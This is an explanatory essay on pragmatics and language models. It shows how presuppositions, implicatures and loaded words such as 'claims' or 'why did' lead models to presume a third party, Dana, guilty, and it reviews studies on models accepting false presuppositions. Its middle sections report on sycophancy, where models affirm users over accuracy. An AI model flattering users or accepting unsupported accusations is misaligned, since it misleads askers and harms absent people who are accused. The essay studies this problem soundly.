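# Unstated inferences language models draw from how a request is phrased

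## What a request conveys beyond what it states

A request to a large language model conveys more than it states. The person or system writing it asserts one claim and takes another for granted, chooses one verb over others with similar meanings, and mentions some facts but not others. Models respond to these choices. When a request concerns someone's conduct, the phrasing may lead the model to treat that person as guilty or dishonest even though no evidence supports it.

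The main terms for such inferences come from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean by their words. Linguists and philosophers of language developed these terms for human conversation, long before language models existed. The terms apply to models well enough to be useful, as long as they are used to describe a model's answers and not its inner workings.

### The Dana file

A personnel investigator gives a model a file. It records that documents disappeared from an account that three employees share, after someone deleted them. Dana is one of the three. The file also mentions that her employer had just turned her down for promotion, and that she says she was ill on the day. It holds no log that ties the deletion to any one person. The investigator might write:

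- (a) "Were the documents deleted by Dana, by someone else, or is it unclear?"
- (b) "Why did Dana delete the documents?"
- (c) "Dana, who had just been refused promotion, had access. Did she do it?"
- (d) "Dana claims she was ill that day."
- (e) any of these with "destroyed" in place of "deleted".

The evidence is the same each time, and a reader who had only the file could not tell who made the deletion. Even wording (a) contains assumptions. It presupposes the deletion, which is harmless because the file records it, and it names Dana but refers to her two colleagues only as "someone else".

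### The basic terms

A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. "Dana deleted the documents" entails that somebody deleted them.

A presupposition is an assumption that a sentence carries even when it is negated or turned into a question. The word or construction that introduces the assumption is called a trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists triggers including "know", "stop", clauses that open with "before" or "after", and phrases such as "the Prime Minister", which presupposes that there is one. "Why did" is also a trigger, so asking why Dana deleted the documents presupposes that she did.

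The common ground of a conversation is what the parties treat as accepted between them. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) counts a claim as part of it when all of them accept the claim for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some reason, which one can do without believing it. One of Stalnaker's examples is presuming innocence in order to be fair. An investigator may privately think that Dana did it and still keep her guilt out of the common ground. We don't need to settle whether a language model has beliefs, because anyone can see when its answer treats a claim as settled.

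Accommodation means silently adding a presupposed claim to the common ground because an utterance requires it. The philosopher David Lewis, who named the process, proposed the rule in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that a missing presupposition comes into existence when someone says something that needs it, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. A model that answers "Why did Dana delete the documents?" with a list of likely motives has accommodated the claim that she deleted them.

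A conversational implicature is something that a speaker's words do not state but that a hearer concludes by assuming the speaker chose them cooperatively. The term comes from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which opens its discussion with an example. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The speaker does not say that the friend might be dishonest, but the remark about prison would be pointless unless the speaker thought so, and the hearer therefore concludes that the speaker does.

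### Two tests

The standard test for presupposition is to negate a sentence, turn it into a question or put it after "if", and see which implications remain. For example, "It was Dana who deleted the documents" can become "It wasn't Dana who deleted the documents" or "Was it Dana who deleted the documents?" A speaker who says either of these still assumes that somebody deleted the documents, but is not committed to Dana having done it. The deletion is therefore a presupposition of the original sentence, and Dana's part in it is an ordinary entailment.

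Wording (b) needs more care, because it is a question already, and negating it ("Why didn't Dana delete the documents?") turns the presupposition into its opposite. One has to put the whole question inside a larger sentence:

- "The investigator doesn't know why Dana deleted the documents."
- "Does the investigator know why Dana deleted the documents?"
- "If the investigator finds out why Dana deleted the documents, the case will close."

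All of them still imply Dana's guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying several embeddings because a single one can be awkward to apply or give a misleading result.

A claim can survive negation without being a presupposition in the strict sense. In "Dana, who had just been refused promotion, did not have access", the refusal survives the negation, but many linguists class such side remarks separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* counts them as conventional implicatures, which are implications that are part of the sentence's meaning, and it puts words like "again" and "stop" under the same heading. The label matters little for the Dana file, because either way the asker has added a claim that the question does not invite anyone to dispute.

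The other test, cancellation, identifies conversational implicatures. A speaker cancels an implicature by adding a statement or changing the context to remove it without contradiction. Wording (c) suggests that the refused promotion gave Dana a motive. The investigator can cancel that suggestion by adding, "I mention the promotion only because the form asks for recent career events." Context can also cancel it, for instance if the request gives the career news of all three employees. A plain statement of guilt cannot be cancelled in either way. "It was Dana who deleted the documents, but nobody deleted them" is a contradiction.

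Presuppositions fall in between. A speaker can deny a presupposition if its trigger is negated or in a question ("It wasn't Dana who deleted them. Nobody did; a clean-up rule removed them"), but not if the trigger is in a plain assertion. The investigator can also avoid the presupposition in wording (b) by asking, "Why did Dana delete the documents, if she did?"

The doubt in "Dana claims she was ill that day" is also cancellable, since the investigator can add "and the clinic's records bear her out". But this doubt comes from the word "claims" and disappears if "says" replaces it. The hint of a motive in the remark about the promotion survives any rephrasing, because it depends on the investigator's having brought the matter up. Grice noted that most implicatures survive rephrasing, except those that depend on the manner of expression.

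"Destroyed" suggests intent, which the speaker can cancel ("destroyed by accident"), but it may also entail more than "deleted" does, since people can often restore a deleted document from a backup. A model that judges the "destroyed" version more harshly could be reacting to the tone or to a real difference in what happened. Separating the two requires stating in the file whether a copy survives.

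### How a model comes to react to wording

Models learn these reactions during training, without anyone having to program them in. In human text, phrasing is correlated with facts. "Why did she delete them?" is usually followed by a reason and seldom by a denial that she did, and writers tend to use "claims" for statements they doubt. A system that learns to predict such text picks up these patterns. Post-training, which uses examples, ratings and rules to turn the text predictor into an assistant, then rewards answers that people find helpful, and a helpful answer depends on working out what the asker wants. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tracked this development in 22 open models. Each model read a short dialogue with two possible replies, such as one frank and one sarcastic, and explained what the speaker meant by each and why a speaker might prefer it.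 GPT-4.1 graded the explanations out of ten against reference answers that human annotators had checked. Models with seven to eight billion parameters averaged about 6 after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. After training on human preferences, scores were generally 8 or higher.

That is evidence that the sensitivity starts in the text and that post-training sharpens it, but it doesn't show what a model does with the sensitivity. A model might be able to explain, if asked, that "Why did Dana delete the documents?" assumes Dana deleted them, and still answer the question without questioning that assumption. Some evidence suggests that rewarding models for helpfulness encourages this. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* found that models of the GPT-4 generation overwhelmingly failed to challenge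 illogical medical requests, although they had the information to do so. Those models are old now, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) similarly found that chatbots trained to sound warm became more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### Conclusions about Dana and conclusions about the asker

A model can use the wording of a request to draw conclusions about the guilt or blame of the person described, here Dana, and about what the asker intends or needs.

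| Wording | Possible conclusion about Dana | Possible conclusion about the asker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "by Dana, by someone else, or is it unclear?" | She is a candidate | Has not decided |
| (b) "Why did Dana delete…?" | She did it | Regards her guilt as settled and wants a motive |
| (c) "who had just been refused promotion" | She had a motive | Suspects her |
| (d) "claims she was ill" | She may have lied | Doubts her account |
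| (e) "destroyed" | If she did it, she meant harm | Takes a grave view of the loss |

The conclusions in the middle column mostly depend on those in the right-hand column. The word "claims" is, at best, evidence that the investigator has doubts. It is evidence about whether Dana was really ill only if the investigator has grounds for those doubts, and whether a model may assume that such grounds exist is a separate question.

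Sometimes a request casts suspicion on the person asking. "How could someone delete documents from a shared account without leaving a trace?" is a sensible question from an investigator, but also from someone who plans to do it. A model that guesses wrongly may refuse an honest asker or help a dishonest one. An honest asker who is refused can at least explain and try again, unlike a third party under suspicion, who takes no part in the conversation.

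### Random variation and open opinions

Models also give different answers to requests that mean the same thing, and much of this variation is random. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different verdicts. Suppose a model blames Dana in 14 of 100 runs when the request reads "Dana says she was ill", and in 17 of 100 when it reads "Dana states that she was ill". Chance could easily explain that gap. If the model blames her in 45 of 100 runs when the request reads "Dana claims she was ill", chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the shift is in the direction the word's meaning would predict. The "says" and "claims" requests are a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the wording under test. Even a consistent gap can have a cause unrelated to meaning. A model may favour whichever option comes first, and wording (a) puts Dana first,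 so a tester should swap the order before interpreting the result.

Deferring to an opinion that the asker states openly, as in "I'm sure Dana did it. Do you agree?", is different from inferring an unstated one. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) define it in *Ask Don't Tell* as favouring responses that affirm the user over critical engagement, and they compared questions with statements in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that they tried 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and that turning statements into questions reduced agreement bias by 24%.

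That advice helps an investigator who would otherwise write "I'm sure Dana did it", but it helps little with wording (b), which is already a question and still contains the accusation.

The line between the two is not sharp. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models on 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", and found that how much trouble the models had acknowledging a user's mistaken belief depended heavily on the expression, so wording matters even when the user states an opinion openly. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses pragmatics to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this account, some apparent flattery may be the ordinary conversational habit of letting presuppositions go unchallenged.

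### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a wording move a judgment about Dana? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the form of an answer. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

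P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Dana is one of three people who share the account. If nothing else separates them, the probability that she deleted the documents is one third, so the odds are 1 to 2. The investigator then writes that Dana "claims" she was ill. Suppose investigators choose "claims" in 60% of cases where the person did it and in 40% of cases where the person did not. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the new odds are 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. If the investigator writes "claims" about everybody's statements, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one third.

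The same calculation shows how strong the evidence would have to be for a model to treat wording (b) as proof. Being 95% sure that Dana did it means having odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds from 1 to 2 requires a likelihood ratio of 38, so the investigator would have to be 38 times as likely to ask "Why did Dana delete the documents?" if Dana had deleted them as if she had not.

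## Presupposition: what a question takes for granted

The wording of a question is rarely enough evidence to settle whether Dana is guilty, yet people accept presupposed claims all the time, and usually they are right to. The theory of accommodation explains both why this habit is reasonable and where it goes wrong.

### How a claim enters the common ground

Lewis compares conversation with baseball. A batter may walk to first base after four balls, which are pitches outside the target area that he doesn't swing at. If he walks after three, he breaks the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, however, the rule of accommodation supplies a missing presupposition and so makes the remark acceptable. That is why it sounds odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." The first half has already established that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.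 Speakers can exploit the rule, and Lewis mentions debaters who each try to get the other to presuppose parts of their own case.

Lewis leaves the limits of the rule open. Stalnaker explains what makes accommodation reasonable, and some of the limits follow from his explanation. In one of his examples Alice says to Bob, who has never heard of any sister, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob's reasoning, slightly simplified, is this:

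1. Alice would not put it that way unless she expected both of them to accept that she has a sister.
2. Alice knows whether she has a sister, and she is being honest.
3. So she has one, and both of them can take it for granted from now on.

The inference depends on the second step. Stalnaker contrasts Alice with a grandson who says that he may someday bore his grandchildren with the kind of stories his grandfather tells him. Nobody concludes that he has grandchildren or ever will, because he is not in a position to know that.

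The question "Why did Dana delete the documents?" passes the first step because the investigator clearly treats Dana's guilt as settled. It fails the second unless there is some reason to think the investigator knows who deleted them. The file contains no such reason, and people who already know what happened seldom need a model to read the file.

Accommodation also works badly for claims that a hearer would want to discuss. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter mentions to her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father, who didn't know she was engaged, doesn't doubt that the fiancé exists, but he is unlikely to treat the engagement as background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presenting new information as if it were already given works only if the information is not contentious or otherwise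 remarkable, so it doesn't work for an accusation, which is both.

Sometimes it makes sense to go along with a presupposition one knows is false. If Alice remarks that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass contains mineral water, he may let the mistake pass. Alice mentions the drink only to identify the man, so correcting her would interrupt the conversation for no benefit. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the presupposition that Dana is guilty, because the whole answer depends on it.

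### Triggers in questions about conduct

Many constructions can carry an accusation into a question. The table gives one example for each of the main triggers.

| Trigger | Question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the…") | "When did the company discover the sabotage?" | There was sabotage |
| Change-of-state verb ("stop", "start") | "Has Dana stopped deleting other people's files?" | She used to delete them |
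| Factive verb ("realise", "regret") | "Does Dana regret deleting the documents?" | She deleted them |
| Clause of time ("before", "after") | "Whom did Dana call before she deleted the documents?" | She deleted them |
| Manner adverb | "Did Dana delete the documents secretly?" | She deleted them |
| Why-question | "Why did Dana delete the documents?" | She deleted them |
| List of alternatives | "Did Dana delete them out of anger or to hide a mistake?" | She deleted them, for one of these two reasons |

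A factive verb presupposes the truth of what follows it. "Realise" is factive and "think" is not, so "Does Dana think that she broke the rules?" leaves open whether she broke them.

Several of these questions invite a yes or a no, and either answer implies that Dana did something wrong. Answering "yes" to whether she has stopped deleting other people's files implies that she used to delete them, and answering "no" implies that she still does. An asker who tells a model to answer only "yes" or "no" therefore prevents it from objecting to what the question presupposes.

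Some triggers are less reliable than others. "Dana didn't know that a backup existed" implies that a backup existed, but "I don't know that Dana deleted the documents" doesn't imply that she deleted them, even though the verb is the same. Stalnaker's approach explains the difference. A speaker who took it for granted that Dana deleted the documents would know that she did, so a speaker who says they don't know can't be presupposing it.

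### Three replies to "Why did Dana delete the documents?"

According to Belnap and Steel's definition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. Every direct answer to the investigator's question has the form "Dana deleted the documents because…". If Dana didn't delete them, any direct answer the addressee gives is false, however well it fits her character or career.

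The model can accept the presupposition and answer, "Probably because her employer had just turned her down for promotion." This answers the question as phrased, and it is a good reply if a log elsewhere shows that Dana made the deletion. If the model has only the file, the reply treats it as fact that Dana made the deletion when that is still an open question.

The model can challenge the presupposition by replying, "The file doesn't show who deleted the documents. Three people had access to the account." The encyclopedia's term for a reply that denies a presupposition is a corrective answer. Here the file doesn't show whether Dana is guilty, so an outright denial would also be a mistake, and the model has to say that the matter is unsettled.

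Or the model can answer conditionally: "If Dana deleted them, the refused promotion is a possible motive, but nothing in the file shows that she did." Because of the "if" clause, the reply as a whole doesn't presuppose that Dana deleted them, just as "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" doesn't commit the speaker to there being a knave. A conditional answer is useful both to an investigator who has other evidence and to one who has none. But it still discusses motives for only one of three suspects. A model can reduce that bias by adding that the file contains no comparable information about her two colleagues.

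A listener can also challenge a presupposition indirectly. In Stalnaker's example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Bob can correct her outright or simply reply that she is ten months old. A model could likewise write, "Whoever deleted the documents may have wanted to hide a mistake." That keeps Dana's guilt out of the common ground, but an investigator who reads quickly may miss the challenge.

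### False presuppositions and eyewitnesses

Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people often fail to challenge what a question takes for granted. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, describes an experiment she ran with Zanni on the word "the". They showed 100 students a short film of an accident involving several cars and then gave them 22 questions. Six were test questions, three about things in the film and three about things that were not. Half the students read these in the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half in the form "Did you see the broken headlight?" Those who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it was in the film.

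Loftus then tested whether a presupposition in one question affects the answer to a later one. 150 students watched a video of a car accident. Half of them answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. The video showed no barn, but a week later 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the second.

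The word "barn" might have been enough to cause this, without any presupposition. Loftus therefore ran another experiment with three groups of 50, who watched a film in which a car hits a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another answered questions that presupposed those things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The control group answered neither. A week later everyone answered the direct questions, and the average share who said yes was:

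- 8.4% in the control group
- 15.6% in the group that had answered the direct questions
- 29.2% in the group that had answered the presupposing questions.

Mentioning an object raised false reports by about 7 percentage points, and presupposing it raised them by about another 14. Some of the extra effect could have come from added detail, since children getting on a bus make a more vivid scene than a bus alone.

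Loftus interprets these results as changes in memory. A presupposition can also shift a judgment when there is no memory to change, which is closer to the situation of a model with an inconclusive file. She cites an experiment by Harris in which people guessed measurements without having seen anything. They guessed 79 inches on average when asked "How tall was the basketball player?" and 69 when asked "How short was the basketball player?"

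### False presuppositions and models

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested whether models accommodate claims that are plainly false. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a leader of one German party had done something at another party's conference. For example, one question was whether the right-wing AfD resented the fact that its co-leader had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The questions combined 23 triggers with three settings (a plain question, a negated one and one containing a word like "possibly"), two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of parties. Three models each answered every question three times, and seven annotators judged whether the answers rejected the false claim, accommodated it or left the matter unclear.

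| Model | Rejected | Accommodated | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 2% | 92% | 6% |

Llama answered that the AfD had indeed taken the language course badly, and added that some members had criticised the event as cooperation with a party they reject.

The plausibility of the false claim made the most difference. GPT-4o accommodated 18% of claims about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also accommodated about 20% of claims that paired the Left party with the centre-left SPD, against about 5% of those that paired it with the AfD. The choice of trigger mattered less. GPT-4o's accommodation rate ranged from 4% for quantifiers such as "every" to 14% for factive verbs, but in the statistical analysis trigger type had no clear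 effect of its own on whether GPT-4o or Llama accommodated or rejected a claim. Whether the question was plain, negated or hedged also made no difference to GPT-4o's responses.

The finding about plausibility works against Dana, because she had access and a possible grievance, which make it entirely plausible that she deleted the documents. A model can reject the language course because it knows something about German parties, but it can't use general knowledge to work out who used a shared account on a particular day. GPT-4o's 84% therefore probably overstates how often it would challenge a question about her. On the other hand, a file that names three account holders gives a careful model something specific to cite in a challenge, and the political questions came with no such document.

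The experiment also can't show that presupposition caused the failures, because every question contained one and Sieker and colleagues did not compare them with prompts that stated the same falsehood outright. They do cite research in which presuppositions persuaded people more than assertions did.

### Where models and people disagree about what a sentence presupposes

A model may fail to challenge a presupposition because it doesn't detect it at all. *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) compared the judgments of six models with downloadable weights to those of human raters, using three existing collections of English sentences. One collection, the CommitmentBank, has 1,200 passages from news, fiction and conversation, each containing a clause introduced by a verb such as "know" or "think". Raters had judged how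 certain the writer or speaker was that the clause was true, on a scale from −3 to 3.

Agreement on that collection was fairly good for the larger models. Llama 3.3 reached a rank correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings when the prompt included a few worked examples and the surrounding text. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the passages in the same order as the raters. Llama 3.2, the worst of the six models, reached 0.44. Agreement was much less reliable on a collection of bare sentences of the form "Someone was told that a particular thing happened". Llama 3.1 scored 0.82 with worked examples and 0.55 without them, and Mistral scored 0.05 without them.

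All six models agreed less with people about factive verbs than about non-factive ones. For Mixtral, another open model, the correlations were 0.44 for factive verbs and 0.65 for non-factive ones. The human ratings don't divide verbs neatly into these two groups, and people treated the clauses after some supposedly non-factive verbs as more certain than those after "know". In human usage, the presupposition of a factive verb is a strong tendency that depends on context rather than a fixed rule, and the models may have missed some of that context.

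Agreement was also lower in all six models when the subject of the verb was female. Llama 3.1 scored 0.67 for female subjects and 0.74 for male ones, and Mixtral scored 0.45 and 0.72. The sentences about women and men differed in other ways too, so Atwell and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3, now a very old model, on sentences in which they replaced "someone" with "a man" or "a woman". Its correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.43 for "someone" to 0.14 for "a man" and 0.10 for "a woman". Most of that fall came from specifying either gender, and the raters had judged only the "someone" version.

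A lower correlation means only that a model and the raters ordered the sentences differently. It doesn't show whether the model inferred too much or too little, so these figures aren't evidence that models presume women guilty. The relevant gender is also that of the verb's subject, who isn't necessarily the accused. In "Maria realised that Dana had deleted the documents", it is Maria's. The result is still a reason to vary names when testing a model, because the model may recognise a presupposition in a sentence about one person and miss it in a sentence about another.

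### Presupposition, confidence or command

If models go along with a false claim because it is presupposed, then a presupposed falsehood should influence them more than the same falsehood in other forms. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its benchmark, EoBench, takes 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and expresses each in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 items. The ways include plain statement, presupposition, command, hearsay, appeal to authority, various degrees of certainty and several tones of voice.

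The model reads one of these expressions and then a direct question. In one run the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?" and in another "Is London the capital of France?" Du and colleagues counted a model as following the false claim only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as keeping to its own knowledge only if it did the reverse. They left out other answers, as well as facts that the model got wrong without any prompting. The score for each expression is then:

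share following = items where the model follows the claim ÷ (items where it follows the claim + items where it keeps to its knowledge)

They ran 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and dropped two that knew too few of the facts. For the other 16, they ranked the expressions within each model and checked which had average ranks that were unlikely to be due to chance.

| Result | Expressions |
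|---|---|
| More persuasive than chance | Child-directed speech, commands ("Remember that…"), formal tone, appeals to authority, suppositions ("Suppose…"), emotional appeals |
| Less persuasive than chance | Counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes…"), weak certainty ("might be"), questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" |
| No clear difference | The other nine, including presupposition, plain statement and strong certainty ("definitely") |

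Presupposition did not stand out. The result is not clean, because the category mixes real presuppositions ("Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?") with side remarks ("The capital of France, London, contains Buckingham Palace"), and an average rank near the middle can hide large effects in particular models. But if presupposing a claim were powerfully persuasive in itself, it should have appeared in the first row.

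Confidence does little better as an explanation. Hedging a claim made it less persuasive, but adding "definitely" did not reliably make it more so. Experiments on a different task suggest that emphatic certainty can even put models on their guard. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 18 expressions in place of "believe", with 500 true and 500 false claims. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user's belief and not about X. Models nevertheless tended to say yes more often when X was true. The gap between true and false claims was:

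- "I vaguely remember": 50 percentage points
- "I am certain": 49
- "I believe": 28
- "I seriously doubt": −14, so models did better when the claim was false.

In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or above for users who were 0% to 80% confident. When the user was "100% confident" of something false, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models checking whether the claim was true when they should have reported the belief. In a sample of 9,000 written-out chains of reasoning, 43% checked the facts. On false claims, the answers from those chains were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four expressions of positive belief. The models disputed a claim that nobody had asked them to assess, which is the opposite of accommodation.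 This shows that models can notice a falsehood unprompted, but it isn't evidence about what persuades them.

The score for "I vaguely remember" needs a correction because "remember" is usually factive, meaning it presupposes that what is remembered is true. A model that answers no to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false may be using the verb correctly, but the test counts this as an error. This can't fully explain the large gaps, because "am certain" is not factive and its gap is almost the same.

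Command fits the EoBench results better. "Remember that…" and "Suppose…" are both instructions, and so is one of the emotional appeals, which tells the model to "just accept" the claim. A high rank for "Suppose…" isn't a fault, because a person told to suppose that London is the capital of France would also answer accordingly. But command doesn't explain the results for formal tone or appeals to authority, which make a claim look well supported. EoBench also can't fully separate command from presupposition, because "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "Don't forget that…" are commands built on factive verbs. A fair test would need commands to accept a claim that don't presuppose it, such as "Record that Dana deleted the documents."

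A difference between the tasks may explain why so many false presuppositions got past the models in the political experiment. In EoBench, a direct question follows the loaded sentence, so the model only has to say whether the claim is true. Sieker and colleagues had the models answer the loaded question itself, so a model had to either go along with the presupposition or depart from what the asker wanted. A model may therefore leave a false claim unchallenged even when it would reject the claim if asked directly. This remains a hypothesis because the two experiments used different models and claims. A simple test is to give the Dana file to two copies of a model and ask one "Why did Dana delete the documents?" and the other "Does the file show that Dana deleted the documents?" If the second copy says no while the first lists motives, the problem lies in how the model handles the question,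 not in how it reads the evidence.

Most of these results come from open models that are small by current standards. GPT-4o, the closed model in the political experiment, dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models and note that these may behave differently. Within EoBench, larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. Models with instruction training also generally followed them less often than those without it, although one Qwen model followed them 18 points more often with the training. Newer systems may well reject more falsehoods about capitals and party conferences. Du and colleagues suspect that larger models resist because they store more knowledge. If that is right, the improvement should help only a little with questions like the one about Dana, where the model has no stored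 fact to check the presupposition against.

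## Implicature: what a speaker's choice of what to say suggests

A request can cast suspicion on Dana without presupposing that she did anything. "Dana, who had just been refused promotion, had access" states two facts that the file supports, yet it makes her look guilty. Readers assume that the writer had a reason for choosing those two facts from the file. Grice's theory explains how hearers infer what a speaker thinks from such a choice, and it helps show where that inference fails.

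### The cooperative principle and its maxims

People usually talk for some shared purpose, such as getting a question answered. Grice's cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. Grice divided the more specific rules, which he called maxims, into four groups.

| Group | What the maxims ask | A departure that could affect Dana |
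|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | A referee is asked about her honesty and doesn't mention it |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for | A colleague accuses her on a hunch |
| Relation | Be relevant | A witness answers a question about the deletion by talking about her working hours |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | A witness uses a long phrase where "deleted" would do |

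Grice thinks similar expectations apply to cooperation of any kind. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Some speakers break a maxim quietly, and may mislead their hearers. Others openly refuse to cooperate, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. An implicature often arises when a speaker plainly departs from a maxim but still seems to be cooperating. The hearer then reasons roughly as follows:

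1. The speaker said p.
2. There is no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating.
3. Saying p would not be cooperative unless the speaker thought q.
4. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.
5. So the speaker has implied q.

The conclusion is about what the speaker thinks, and q may still be false.

### Three implicatures about guilt or intent

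Grice's example of an implicature of quantity is a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. Suppose Dana's employer asks her former manager whether she can be trusted with confidential records, and the manager writes back, "Dana is always punctual." The employer can reason like this:

1. The reply gives less information than the question called for.
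2. The manager is willing to cooperate, since otherwise there would be no reason to reply.
3. The manager supervised Dana and must know whether she is trustworthy.
4. So the manager is holding back something that they would rather not write down.
5. The most likely candidate is that they don't trust her.

Steps 2 and 3 can both fail. If company policy allows managers to comment only on attendance, the manager has opted out of answering the question. If Dana never handled confidential records in that job, the manager may not know the answer. In another of Grice's examples, a speaker says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France", which implies that the speaker doesn't know which town. A model that treats the reference as a warning about Dana therefore favors one explanation of the manager's silence over at least two others.

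As an example of an implicature of relevance, suppose the investigator asks a colleague, "Who deleted the documents?" and the colleague replies, "Dana stayed late on Tuesday." Literally, this doesn't answer the question. But the colleague seems to be trying to help, and the reply helps only if Dana's staying late is relevant to who deleted the documents. The colleague can expect the investigator to see that. The implicature is that Dana did it, or that she may have. The weaker version is enough to make the reply relevant, so the reasoning doesn't support a summary that says "a colleague identified Dana."

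Implicatures of manner depend on how a speaker phrases something. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song. The reviewer could have written "sang", so the reader concludes that the performance was dreadful. Similarly, a witness might say, "Dana did something on the computer, and after that the documents weren't there." This is longer and vaguer than "Dana deleted the documents". The witness presumably knows the word "deleted" and must have had a reason to avoid it. "Deleted" usually describes a deliberate act, so a listener would naturally conclude that Dana may have lost the documents by accident.

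But the witness might also have avoided the word because they couldn't see the screen. Grice accepts that several explanations may fit a remark equally well, and then the remark implies only that one of them is true.

He also notes that unnecessary information can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. This is a risk with the refused promotion, and also when askers volunteer that they have permission to do something, since a model may take the assurance as a warning sign.

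### A worked example: "some" and "all"

Later theorists revised Grice's list of maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-Gricean theories modify his principles, while relevance theories replace them with a principle of communicative efficiency. The Rational Speech Act model replaces them with a calculation. As Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set it out, a listener reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener who takes everything literally. For a state of the world w and an utterance u:

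- Literal listener: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ truth(u, w) × P(w)
- Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ P_Lit(w | u)^α
- Pragmatic listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

Here truth(u, w) is 1 if the utterance u is true in world w and 0 if it is false. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone speaks, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative wording. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for each possibility and scales the results to add up to 1.

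Suppose a technician checks the shared account and reports, "Some of the files were deleted." Either only some of the files were deleted, or all of them were. The difference may bear on intent, because a person who deletes only some files probably chose them, while a clean-up rule might empty the whole account. Assume that the two possibilities are equally likely, that the technician chooses between "some" and "all", and that α is 1.

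1. "Some" is literally true in both worlds, so the literal listener stays at 50/50 after hearing it. "All" is true in only one world, so it would make the literal listener certain.
2. If all the files were deleted, "all" would give the literal listener a probability of 1 for the truth, and "some" would give 1/2. The speaker chooses in proportion to these numbers and so says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 1/3. If only some were deleted, "all" would be false and the speaker always says "some".
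3. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares 1 × 1/2 for "not all" with 1/3 × 1/2 for "all". The probability of "not all" is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, or 75%.

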